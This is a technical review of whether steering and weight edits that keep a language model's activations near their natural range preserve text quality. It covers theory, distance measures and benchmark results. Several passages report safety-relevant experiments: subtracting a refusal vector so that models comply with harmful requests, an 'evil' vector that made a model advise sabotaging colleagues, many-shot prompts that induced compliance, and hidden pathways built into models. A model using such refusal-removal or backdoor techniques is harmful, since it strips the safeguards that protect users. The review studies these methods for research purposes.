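# Does Keeping Language-Model Interventions Within the Training Distribution Preserve Output Quality?

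## What it means for an intervention to stay in distribution

A language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. People who want a model to be more truthful or less toxic can rewrite the prompt or change the model itself. An intervention, or edit, is any deliberate change to a model's internal activity, weights (the numbers it learned in training) or training objective that aims to alter its behaviour. Strong interventions often ruin the text. A model pushed hard towards a topic, for example, may repeat one phrase or produce ungrammatical sentences. A common hypothesis is that the edit drives the model into internal states, or towards outputs, unlike those it learned from, and the rest of the network handles them badly. If so, edits that keep states and outputs similar to those the model learned from should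 leave quality intact.

### How a model computes, and where people edit it

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights used in much early work, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value for one token at one layer an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The model's software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a disturbance at one token can affect all the text that follows.

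Steering edits activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that represents a concept or trait, and α is the steering strength. Researchers usually compute v by running the model on prompts that show the trait and prompts that lack it, averaging each group's activations at one layer, and subtracting one average from the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to GPT-2-XL's residual stream, and the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered towards truthfulness by shifting only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They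 measured α in standard deviations of the head's ordinary activity along the chosen direction.

Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, by training the model further on new examples. A popular economical version, LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. Other weight edits alter a few matrices directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put these methods and steering into one formula. A linear step inside a layer computes Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b a constant vector. An edit turns this into (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb), so the output of that step moves by

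Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

Steering is the case with no ΔW, so it adds the same vector for every input, while a weight edit adds a vector that depends on h. With the formula, we can ask how far either kind of edit moves the activations. The answer is harder to interpret when fine-tuning changes every layer, because the later layers that use the moved activations have changed too.

### Early worries

Researchers have worried about unfamiliar states almost since they began editing language models' activations. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) adjusted a model's stored activations at each token so that a small classifier would rate the coming text as, for example, positive or about science. They warned that, without safeguards, this procedure soon produces low-probability text that scores well on the classifier but reads as nonsense. They therefore added a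 term that pulled the edited model's predictions back towards those of the unedited one, and blended the two sets of predictions before picking each token.

Turner and colleagues found the same limit. They could greatly increase the "weddingness" of GPT-2-XL's text before the model lost general competence, but their strength setting "cannot be increased indefinitely". At a strength of 100, a wedding vector produced "I don't know what i n the being of it".

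Natural activations seem to cluster near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space around it, called the activation manifold, and a state away from that surface is called off-manifold. Commenters on a forum post about a new way of finding steering vectors raised questions that later papers tried to answer. One pointed out that nothing keeps such vectors on the manifold, so they may show what a network can be made to do but little about what it does when left alone. Another suggested fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the model's activations and allowing only edits that land where its density is high. A newcomer asked how anyone could know whether an edit was on-manifold and why staying there was so important, noting that samples of text might describe later layers poorly and that real users type strange prompts too.

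The reply conceded that estimating the manifold from samples was "sketchy", that staying on it was not always the right aim (someone hunting for a hidden backdoor would have to leave it), and that steering vectors could be useful off it. The newcomer had also proposed searching for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector, and treating failure as a sign that the vector is off-manifold. The objection was that a search over token strings is so flexible that passing would prove little. Most of this exchange concerned whether steering explains a model's ordinary workings. Whether off-manifold states produce bad text is a separate question, since an edit can produce good text without explaining those workings, or explain them and still produce bad text.

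### Three meanings of "in distribution"

In one usage, an edit is in distribution if the edited activation lies in the natural range, the region where activations fall when the model processes ordinary text with no intervention. The strictest version requires that some actual prompt produce exactly the edited activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that steered activations almost never meet this requirement. Nearly every steered model fails it, including those that write good text, so it cannot separate good edits from bad ones. Most researchers therefore require only that the edited activation lie within some distance of natural ones.

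The phrase can also apply to outputs, in which case an edited model stays in distribution if its text would be probable under the original model. Dathathri and colleagues enforced this with their corrective term. This usage requires no assumptions about what happens inside the network.

In the remaining usage, which concerns training data, fine-tuning examples are in distribution if they resemble what the model would have written itself. Answers sampled from the model do, but answers in someone else's style may not. Li and colleagues report a possible example. They fine-tuned a model on a benchmark's ready-made answers as a comparison for their steering method. That training alone moved the model's predictions on ordinary web text drastically away from the original model's, and they had to alternate it with further training on web text. The dataset was also small and narrow, so the style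 of the answers may not be the only cause.

An intervention can be in distribution in one sense but not in another. An edit can push an activation far outside its natural range without changing the output, if later layers ignore the direction of the edit. Conversely, an activation copied from one prompt into the middle of another is natural in itself, since the model produced it, but would never have arisen in its new context. "Out-of-distribution" can also describe the input, whether or not the edit puts the model in an unusual state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way when it describes steering vectors as generalising poorly to "out-of-distribution" prompts, meaning prompts unlike those used to build the vector.

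Nobody checks an edit against everything a model saw in training, because training corpora run to trillions of tokens and most developers keep them private. Researchers use a stand-in, and their choice affects whether an edit counts as in distribution. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one billion activations collected by running models over FineWeb, a public set of web pages that developers often use for training. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that adjusts steering strength to each input, uses a much narrower reference, the activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) takes the natural range from templated sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". A state outside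 the range of a few thousand templated sentences may be common in web text, and one typical of web text may fall outside the range for prompts that lead to a refusal. Whether an intervention is in distribution therefore depends on the reference set, the measure and the cut-off.

### Measuring the distance

Four measures recur in this literature. Three of them compare activations, and KL divergence compares predictions.

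Nearest-neighbour distance is the straight-line distance from an edited activation to the closest one in the reference set. If the reference set contains (0, 0) and (3, 4), an edited activation at (3, 5) scores 1. The measure requires no assumption about the shape of the natural range, but its value shrinks as the reference set grows. It also doesn't account for context, so an activation copied from another prompt scores zero if that prompt is in the set.

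Mahalanobis distance takes account of the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. For an activation h and a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A step of 5 from the mean is 0.5 standard deviations along the first axis and 5 along the second. Vogels and colleagues preferred this scaled distance to straight-line distance because they expected natural activations to vary little along the steering direction. They called an activation in-distribution if its distance fell below the 95th percentile of distances in their reference set, so about one natural activation in twenty counts as outside the distribution.

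The covariance of thousands of dimensions is hard to estimate, so Liu and Chen first compressed the activations to the 200 directions of greatest variation. Because compression ignores movement along the discarded directions, they added a penalty for whatever it left out.

Fréchet distance compares two whole clouds of activations, for instance a batch of edited ones and a batch of natural ones. In the form common in machine learning it is

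‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two clouds of identical spread whose centres lie 2 apart score 4. Because the formula uses only means and covariances, it cannot detect that a cloud has left a curved surface while keeping the same average and spread.

The raw distances also need a baseline from the same model. Luo and colleagues measured the distance between two samples of real activations and got 0.22 for a Llama model with about one billion weights and 2.60 for one with eight billion. They also measured activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features, any of which can serve as a steering vector. The rebuilt activations scored 1.99 in the smaller model and 6.91 in the larger one. A score of 2 would therefore be a clear departure from real activations in the smaller model,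 but in the larger one it would be less than the distance between two real samples.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares the edited model's next-token probabilities p with the original's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

If the original model gives "Paris" 90% and "Rome" 10%, and the edited model gives each 50%, the KL divergence of the edited model from the original is about 0.51. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without its direction. Li and colleagues averaged KL divergence over web text to measure how far their steering had moved the model in general, and used the result when choosing the steering strength. A large change on the few prompts that matter can occur even when the average is low. Any edit is also meant to cause some divergence, since a model that predicts exactly as before has not changed its behaviour.

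### The parts of output quality

Output quality has several components, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another. Fluency is whether text reads as natural, grammatical language, whatever its content. Coherence is whether the sentences make sense together. A model follows instructions if it does the task it was given, and it retains its abilities if it can still answer factual questions or solve problems as it could before the intervention. Acceptable conduct covers honesty and avoiding harm.

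Turner and colleagues give an example of output that is fluent but false. They subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", multiplied the difference by ten, and added it to GPT-2-XL's activations. The edited model continued the prompt "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" with "the Vatican" and went on in good English about the dome of St. Peter's. A fluency score would not detect the error. The unedited model placed the tower in Paris but, just as fluently, called it a gift from the United States and said it was also known as the Arc de Triomphe.

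A model can also be truthful without being useful. For example, a model that replies "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied their truthfulness score by an informativeness score, and they found that stronger steering made the model more truthful but less helpful.

The intended effect of an edit needs a separate score from all of these. Xu and colleagues distinguish preference, the tendency towards the target concept, from utility, the ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer in the right format. In their example of a request for a restaurant review, a rave and a complaint differ in preference but have equal utility. The string "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" lacks utility because it is incoherent. An offer of a Python script for collecting restaurant data reads well but lacks utility because it ignores the request.

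Preference and utility are both calculated from a pair of matched answers, one on each side of the concept. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility depends on the sum of those probabilities, also on a logarithmic scale. This avoids a common problem with grading finished text, where garbled output can hide a strong pull towards the concept. However, a model loses utility if it shifts probability to a third answer that is equally good.

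Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and researchers often use it as a proxy for fluency. If the scoring model is the original, unedited one, low perplexity is also what "in distribution" means for outputs. An experiment that defined both quality and "in distribution" this way would find that leaving the distribution harms quality, but the finding would be true by definition. Turner and colleagues scored their steered text with a separate model, which makes the test less circular, though models trained on similar text often assign similar probabilities. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, does not rely on raw probability, but its grades have their own biases.

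### Three claims

People who recommend staying in distribution may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that pushing activations outside their natural range lowers output quality. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) states confidently that adding a vector does not guarantee that the result stays on the manifold, and that the drift shows up as lost fluency, higher perplexity and repetition. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) is more cautious, saying that fluency loss at high strength is "possibly" due to activations leaving the manifold.

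The caution is reasonable because raising α moves activations further from natural ones and also strengthens the concept. A model pushed too strongly toward weddings might write badly for that reason alone, so either change could explain why quality falls as α rises. Testing whether distance itself harms quality requires comparing edits that have the same effect but move activations different distances from natural ones.

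An edit would count against the harm claim if it moved activations far outside the range, on a measure chosen beforehand, and left the text as good as before. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show algebraically that such edits exist in principle, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the next weight matrix W sends a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h has no effect on that step, however large v is. They call such departures harmless, and call departures "pernicious" if they switch on pathways the model does not use on natural inputs or change its behaviour in ways an experimenter might miss. Their subject is the explanation of mechanisms, but a departure that has no effect on any later computation cannot make the text worse either. Random vectors are another candidate, since Turner and colleagues found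 that GPT-2-XL was robust to them. The harm claim therefore cannot hold for every departure. It can still hold as a tendency if the measure of distance predicts the damage before anyone has read the output, but otherwise it reduces to the tautology that harmful departures do harm.

The protection claim is that keeping an edit in distribution preserves quality when the intended effect is held equal. Effect must be held equal because turning α down until the edit does nothing also protects fluency. The standard comparison is a trade-off curve, which plots intended effect against fluency over many strengths. Luo and colleagues report that moving steered activations back towards the manifold improves fluency at the same steering effect. If the constrained and unconstrained methods traced the same curve, the constraint would be just an indirect way of choosing a smaller α, and the claim would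 fail for that method. The claim would also weaken if a constraint unrelated to the natural range, such as a cap on the size of the edit, did equally well.

Even if interventions that push a model outside its training distribution damage its output, keeping them within the distribution may not help. The desired behaviour may only be reachable through unnatural states, and a constraint would then remove the intended effect along with the damage.

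The sufficiency claim, the most ambitious of the three, is that an edit which stays in distribution produces good output. Taken literally, it is false, because an unedited model is in distribution by construction and can still produce bad output. Unedited GPT-2-XL confused the Eiffel Tower with the Arc de Triomphe. Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, scored 32.5% for truthfulness on a benchmark of common misconceptions before Li and colleagues steered it and 65.1% afterward. Web text contains errors and abuse, so the activations that go with them are also within the natural range.

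A more defensible claim is that an edit which stays in distribution adds no faults that the original model lacked. An edited model that passes the distance test and writes fluently, but lies or obeys harmful requests more often than before, would be evidence against this claim. A right answer reached through the wrong mechanism would be a subtler warning. Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into several models and found that edits that worked through these pathways were often closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism.

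## Theory: reachable states and models of decay

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never exactly match those of an actual prompt, but their proof does not address how close the two are. To explain why some edits ruin text and others leave it intact, the hypothesis needs a theory in which activations can be nearer to or farther from those of actual prompts. Xu and colleagues have proposed one.

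### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token position, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Adding a randomly drawn vector to one of these activations has no chance of landing exactly on another, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half.

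Steering vectors are not random, though. Researchers compute them from the model's own activations, so a vector might happen to equal the difference between two reachable points. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues use a method from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a transformer's activations are real-analytic functions of its weights. A function is real-analytic if it equals a power series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

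Nikolaou and colleagues used this property to prove that different prompts almost surely give different activations. For two prompts s and s′ they define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the model's weights and r for the activation at the last token. The function is zero only where the two activations coincide. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere, so the weights that cause a collision have no volume. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, which avoid any such set with probability one. Each step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Trained models therefore avoid collisions too.

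For steering, Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two activations with a steered one. A difference-of-means vector is an average of some activations minus an average of others, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. The squared distance between the steered activation and its target is therefore real-analytic too. They then only have to find one setting of the weights at which the steered activation does not equal its target.

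They build that setting by hand. For two prompts of the same length that end in different tokens, they switch off everything in the model except the vectors that represent individual tokens, and give the two final tokens perpendicular vectors e₁ and e₂. The steered activation e₁ + v equals e₂ only if v = e₂ − e₁, which would require every positive prompt to end in the second token and every negative prompt to end in the first. If the prompts differ only earlier on, the construction uses an attention head that carries information forward from the first mismatch. In each case the distance is non-zero at the constructed setting, so the probability of an exact match is zero.

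The proof assumes that each contrast set has at least two prompts, that prompt lengths vary, and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. Mishra and colleagues say all practical sets meet these conditions. Taken literally, the last condition fails for most chat models, because their software starts every prompt with the same tokens. The proof looks fixable, since tokens shared by both sets tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. This version of the theorem also doesn't cover the vector that Turner and colleagues made from the single pair "Love" and "Hate", because each side has only one prompt.

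A steered activation can still match a natural one if v is exactly the difference between two prompts' natural activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token, where the same vector is added to a different activation, so no prompt can reproduce the steered model's activations through a whole passage.

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of initial weights, so someone could still deliberately construct a model that violates the theorem. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It does not cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers in very few bits to save memory.

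### Searching for a matching prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also devised an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. Each activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so SIPIT can recover the tokens one at a time, in order. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

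Mishra and colleagues applied SIPIT to three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each: a refusal vector, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when subtracted, and an "evil" vector, which gives it a malicious character when added. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token of every prompt when the activations were steered.

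They then forced the algorithm to accept the nearest token at each position. In most cases this rebuilt the original prompt exactly, even under strong steering. For example, when asked how to get ahead in a career, the steered Llama model recommended sabotaging people who stood in the way. The reconstructed prompt was the same question, which the model answered without steering by giving ordinary advice about goals and networking. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt.

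SIPIT only considers prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test request. The Llama model began to comply at around 32 examples, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as more examples were added. In another test, the model was told to copy out a steered answer and did so word for word, but the activations still did not match. Prompting can therefore reproduce a steered output even when it cannot reproduce the steered state behind it. These searches covered a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the case that no prompt reproduces the steered activations rests on the theorem.

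The gaps between reachable activations exist because prompts consist of discrete tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied what happens if someone can feed a transformer any vectors at all in place of the ones that represent tokens. In that case every activation is reachable. Each part of a modern transformer block computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is layer normalization, a step that rescales a vector to a standard length. To reach a target y, one needs an input x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalized vectors have limited length, so the right-hand side stays inside some ball no matter how long x is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required input. Jiang and Haghtalab used the freedom to choose input vectors to make GPT-2,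 a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. A steered activation is thus a state that the architecture allows but that no text happens to produce. Whether the later layers handle it well is a separate matter.

### Why exact reachability cannot explain quality

The non-existence theorem holds at any non-zero steering strength. A steering vector scaled to one millionth of its size will leave the text unchanged, yet the edited activation will almost surely match no prompt. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the "evil" vector gave usable text on the Llama and Gemma models at a strength of 1, but what they call "garbage" at a strength of 2. The theorem applies at both strengths, so it cannot explain why only the higher one failed.

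The claim of harm must therefore be about how far an activation is from natural ones. For a rough sense of scale, Nikolaou and colleagues found that among 100,000 prompts, the two most similar last-token activations in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They also proved that SIPIT still recovers a prompt if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that token. An edit that small moves the activation outside the set of reachable states, but the activation still identifies the original prompt.

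Distance to the nearest prompt is only one possible measure, however, and neither group tested whether it predicts text quality. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations are to natural ones for future work.

### A model of gradual decay

Xu and colleagues start from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that steering with strength m adds a fixed amount, a × m, to a model's log-odds for a concept. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative below 50% and positive above it. Adding 2 to log-odds of −2 raises the probability from 12% to 50%, and adding 4 raises it to 88%.

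Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about personality. A formula combining the steering term with the number of examples in the prompt predicted a Llama model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The linear relationship held only over a limited range of strengths, and they confined their main analysis to that range. They suggested that stronger steering pushes activations into a region where their model of belief no longer applies.

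Xu and colleagues set out to describe what happens there. To separate preference from utility, they assume that the probability of each answer in a matched pair is a product of two independent parts:

P(positive answer) = P(valid answer) × P(positive preference)

P(negative answer) = P(valid answer) × P(negative preference)

Dividing one equation by the other leaves only preference. Because the two preferences add up to 1, adding the equations leaves only validity, which serves as utility. If a model gives the positive answer a probability of 0.3 and the negative one 0.1, the preference log-odds are log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, and the utility log-odds are log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4.

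They measured both scores on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, while varying the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct edits to a weight matrix. All three gave similar curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strength, then levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero strength and fell on both sides before levelling off.

To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues assume that when the model processes inputs it handles well, its activations lie within a small distance of a manifold M with high probability. They also assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the remaining layers can turn it into text, and that validity never increases with distance from M. They write D(m) for the average validity after an edit of strength m, and assume that D(m) falls as the edit gets stronger and that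 this fall accounts for most of the loss of ability.

The model thus assumes the harm claim. An edit that doesn't affect what later layers compute, which Grant and colleagues call harmless, would be an exception.

For positive strengths, the validity factor is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the line of edited activations crosses the manifold, L sets how far an activation can move before validity drops much, and p controls how steeply it then falls. Negative strengths have their own values for these three parameters. Utility log-odds are βD(m) + b, where β and b are constants. Preference log-odds have an additional term for the push along the concept direction, so they are (am + β)D(m) + b, with their own constants.

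Suppose m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1. Let the utility log-odds be 4D − 1 and the preference log-odds 2mD.

| Strength m | Validity D | Utility log-odds | Utility probability | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

At a strength of 4, the model has lost half its utility and shows no more preference for the concept than at a strength of 1. This matches the common experience that turning up a steering vector eventually stops helping. The outcome at high strength depends on p, because the term amD(m) is then proportional to m^(1−2p). Preference keeps growing if p is below one half, levels off if p equals one half, and falls if p is larger.

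### How much the fits show

The curves match the data closely. R² measures the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. Across two models, three datasets and seven ways of making an edit, all 42 utility fits had an R² of at least 0.96. For preference, 36 of the 42 fits had an R² of at least 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83.

But a utility curve has eight adjustable constants, and a preference curve has nine. Many smooth functions with that many constants could fit a curve that rises, bends and flattens.

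A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and use them to predict results on another. This predicted utility well for steering vectors, with an R² of 0.96 or more in all but one case. It was less reliable for weight edits. On Qwen, the prediction of preference for one weight edit had an R² of −12.03, far worse than guessing the average. Xu and colleagues suggest that edits whose effect depends on the input are more sensitive to a change of questions. The test sets were also small, with eight questions per concept in the dataset that gave the worst result.

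Even a perfect prediction of the decline would not establish its cause. Xu and colleagues always plot their results against steering strength, and they don't measure how far any edited activation lies from natural ones in either the main experiments or the appendices. They interpret m₊ as the point where the edit crosses the manifold and L as a sign of how sharply the direction leaves it, but they obtain both constants by fitting the curve. They could have tested this interpretation by measuring distance separately and checking whether it predicts the constants.

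In some cases a slight edit increased utility, which does not fit their geometry well. They suggest that the unedited activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". An unedited activation is natural by definition, so a manifold that excludes it is not quite the natural range, though a small offset is compatible with their assumption that activations lie near the manifold and not exactly on it. A simpler explanation is also possible, because utility is the total probability of two particular answers, and a small push towards the topic or style the answers share could make both more likely.

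### SPLIT: a training objective based on the analysis

Xu and colleagues also used their two scores to design a way of training edits, called SPLIT. Let ℓₚ and ℓₙ be the losses on the positive and negative answers, where a lower loss means that the model finds the answer more probable. SPLIT minimizes

λₚℓₚ + λₙℓₙ + γ max(0, θ − (ℓₙ − ℓₚ))

The weights λₚ, λₙ and γ set the balance between the terms. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term penalizes the edit until the positive answer leads the negative one by a margin θ.

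Xu and colleagues compared SPLIT with ordinary training on examples and with RePS, an earlier objective that also trains on preferences. The main benchmark was AxBench, in which an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. SPLIT had the highest concept score for every combination of model and type of edit, and the highest harmonic mean of the three scores in four of the six combinations. On Gemma, its harmonic mean for steering vectors was 1.65, against 1.56 for RePS and 1.45 for ordinary training, but RePS was slightly ahead for LoRA and direct weight edits. On Qwen, SPLIT led RePS by less than 0.01. They describe the improvements as "sometimes incremental".

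These results provide little evidence about the protection claim. SPLIT contains no term for distance from natural activations, so it could succeed even if the manifold account were wrong. The published comparison gives only the concept score and the harmonic mean. The mean rises with the concept score even if fluency stays the same, so it cannot show whether SPLIT preserved quality at equal effect.

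### The same curve without a manifold

A rival theory predicts much the same shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that turns an activation into next-token scores with a single matrix, and assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Adding a steering vector with strength α changes the score of each token z by αM(z), plus a constant that is the same for every token. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without it.

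They measure quality by cross-entropy, the average surprise of the model at the correct next token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, cross-entropy rises by approximately

½ × Var(M) × α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would predict, averaged over contexts. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and steering favours one and disfavours the other, with M = 1 and M = −1. The variance is 1, so a strength of 0.2 raises cross-entropy by about 0.02, and doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss.

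In this simplified model, the output matrix treats every state in the same way, so activations don't become harder to decode as they move. Quality falls because the language model had already learned the right probabilities, and steering changes them when nothing in the text justifies the change. At very high steering strength, nearly all the probability goes to the few tokens with the largest M(z), which would make the text repetitive.

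Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a separate result about very strong steering in real transformers, which have many layers and normalize their activations. Each later layer normalizes its input, so the amount it adds stays limited while αv keeps growing. The final normalization then removes the length of the total and leaves only the direction of v. Every prompt therefore gets almost the same next-token probabilities, and cross-entropy stops rising. In the models they tested, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape around zero steering strength and plateaued at high strength.

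The validity factor of Xu and colleagues behaves the same way. When m₊ is zero, D(m) is close to 1 − (p/L)m² at low strength, so the loss of quality again grows with the square of the strength. At high strength, D approaches zero and utility levels off. Both accounts therefore predict a curve with a rounded top and a flat tail, so such a curve cannot show which is right.

The rival theory does not refute the harm claim either, because its simplified model unrealistically assumes that each context contains a single concept, and because an activation dominated by αv is also very far from natural ones. Both processes may contribute to the damage. An experiment could separate them by moving activations equally far along the concept direction while varying how far they end up from the natural range. If Xu and colleagues are right, the more distant activations should produce worse text. In the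 simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, distance matters only if it changes the token scores.

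## Observation: what happens to text as steering gets stronger

Xu and colleagues and Taimeskhanov and colleagues disagree about why steering damages text, but both expect stronger steering to damage it more. Experiments on many models largely support this expectation, though the amount of damage also depends on the method, the concept and the direction of the push.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

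*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The task was to make the models write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, in response to a generic prompt such as "Tell a story".

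They tried three steering methods. The first was Li and colleagues' method, and the second added the average difference between contrasting examples. The third, Linear AcT, fits a linear map that makes activations from other text resemble activations from text about the concept. For comparison, they prompted the models to specialise in the concept and fine-tuned them with LoRA on 400 sentences about it. They generated 1,000 passages of up to 100 tokens for each combination of model, method and concept.

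An LLM judge scored each passage from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following. To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 passages themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance matches and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.78 for presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. The judge and the researchers gave opposite extreme scores for fluency to only 15 passages. Agreement on instruction following was lower mainly because the judge gave full marks to passages that merely restated the request.

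In the base models, steering that succeeded in introducing the concept sharply reduced fluency and instruction following. At least part of the loss came from repetition. Linear AcT, for instance, made one model write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Linear AcT is designed to make edited activations resemble natural ones, so this example is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is weak because nobody measured how closely the edited activations resembled natural ones.

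Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concepts more reliably than steering did, and with less damage. A prompted model is in distribution in the strictest sense, because an actual prompt produces all its activations. Its advantage is therefore consistent with the claim that staying in distribution protects quality, but prompting also differs from steering in other ways. It draws on the model's training in following instructions, and it lets the model mention carrots where they suit the story, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes equally hard at every token.

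*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that this flexibility matters. It treats prompting as a kind of steering and trains simple edits, called PSR models, to imitate prompting's effect on activations. Popular steering methods imitated prompting poorly, and edits that learned a separate strength for each token worked better. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an edit that imitates prompting may also leave activations closer to natural ones.

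The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxic language. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke it, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Keeping activations natural may therefore limit what an intervention can achieve, although the researchers used simple prompts to reduce toxicity and caution that better ones might reduce it more.

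### Turning up the strength

Macocco and colleagues mainly compared methods. The standard source on strength is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used for SPLIT. Wu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Gemma models with two and nine billion weights towards 500 concepts, at 14 strengths per method. As strength rose, the answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction under every method. The concept score generally kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, as it does in Xu and colleagues' model when validity drops quickly. Wu and colleagues also scored fluency at each strength, but their stated conclusion about strength concerns relevance.

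They then chose the best strength for each method and concept and took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any score is zero. Prompting averaged 0.89 out of 2, difference-of-means steering 0.24 and sparse-autoencoder features 0.17. Later work disputes the figure for sparse-autoencoder features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that the result depends on choosing the right features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that such features can beat simple baselines.

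Newer methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's score. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models to see whether the improvement holds when side effects are also measured. The eleven side effects included loss of fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability, and changes in social bias and refusals. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects on average.

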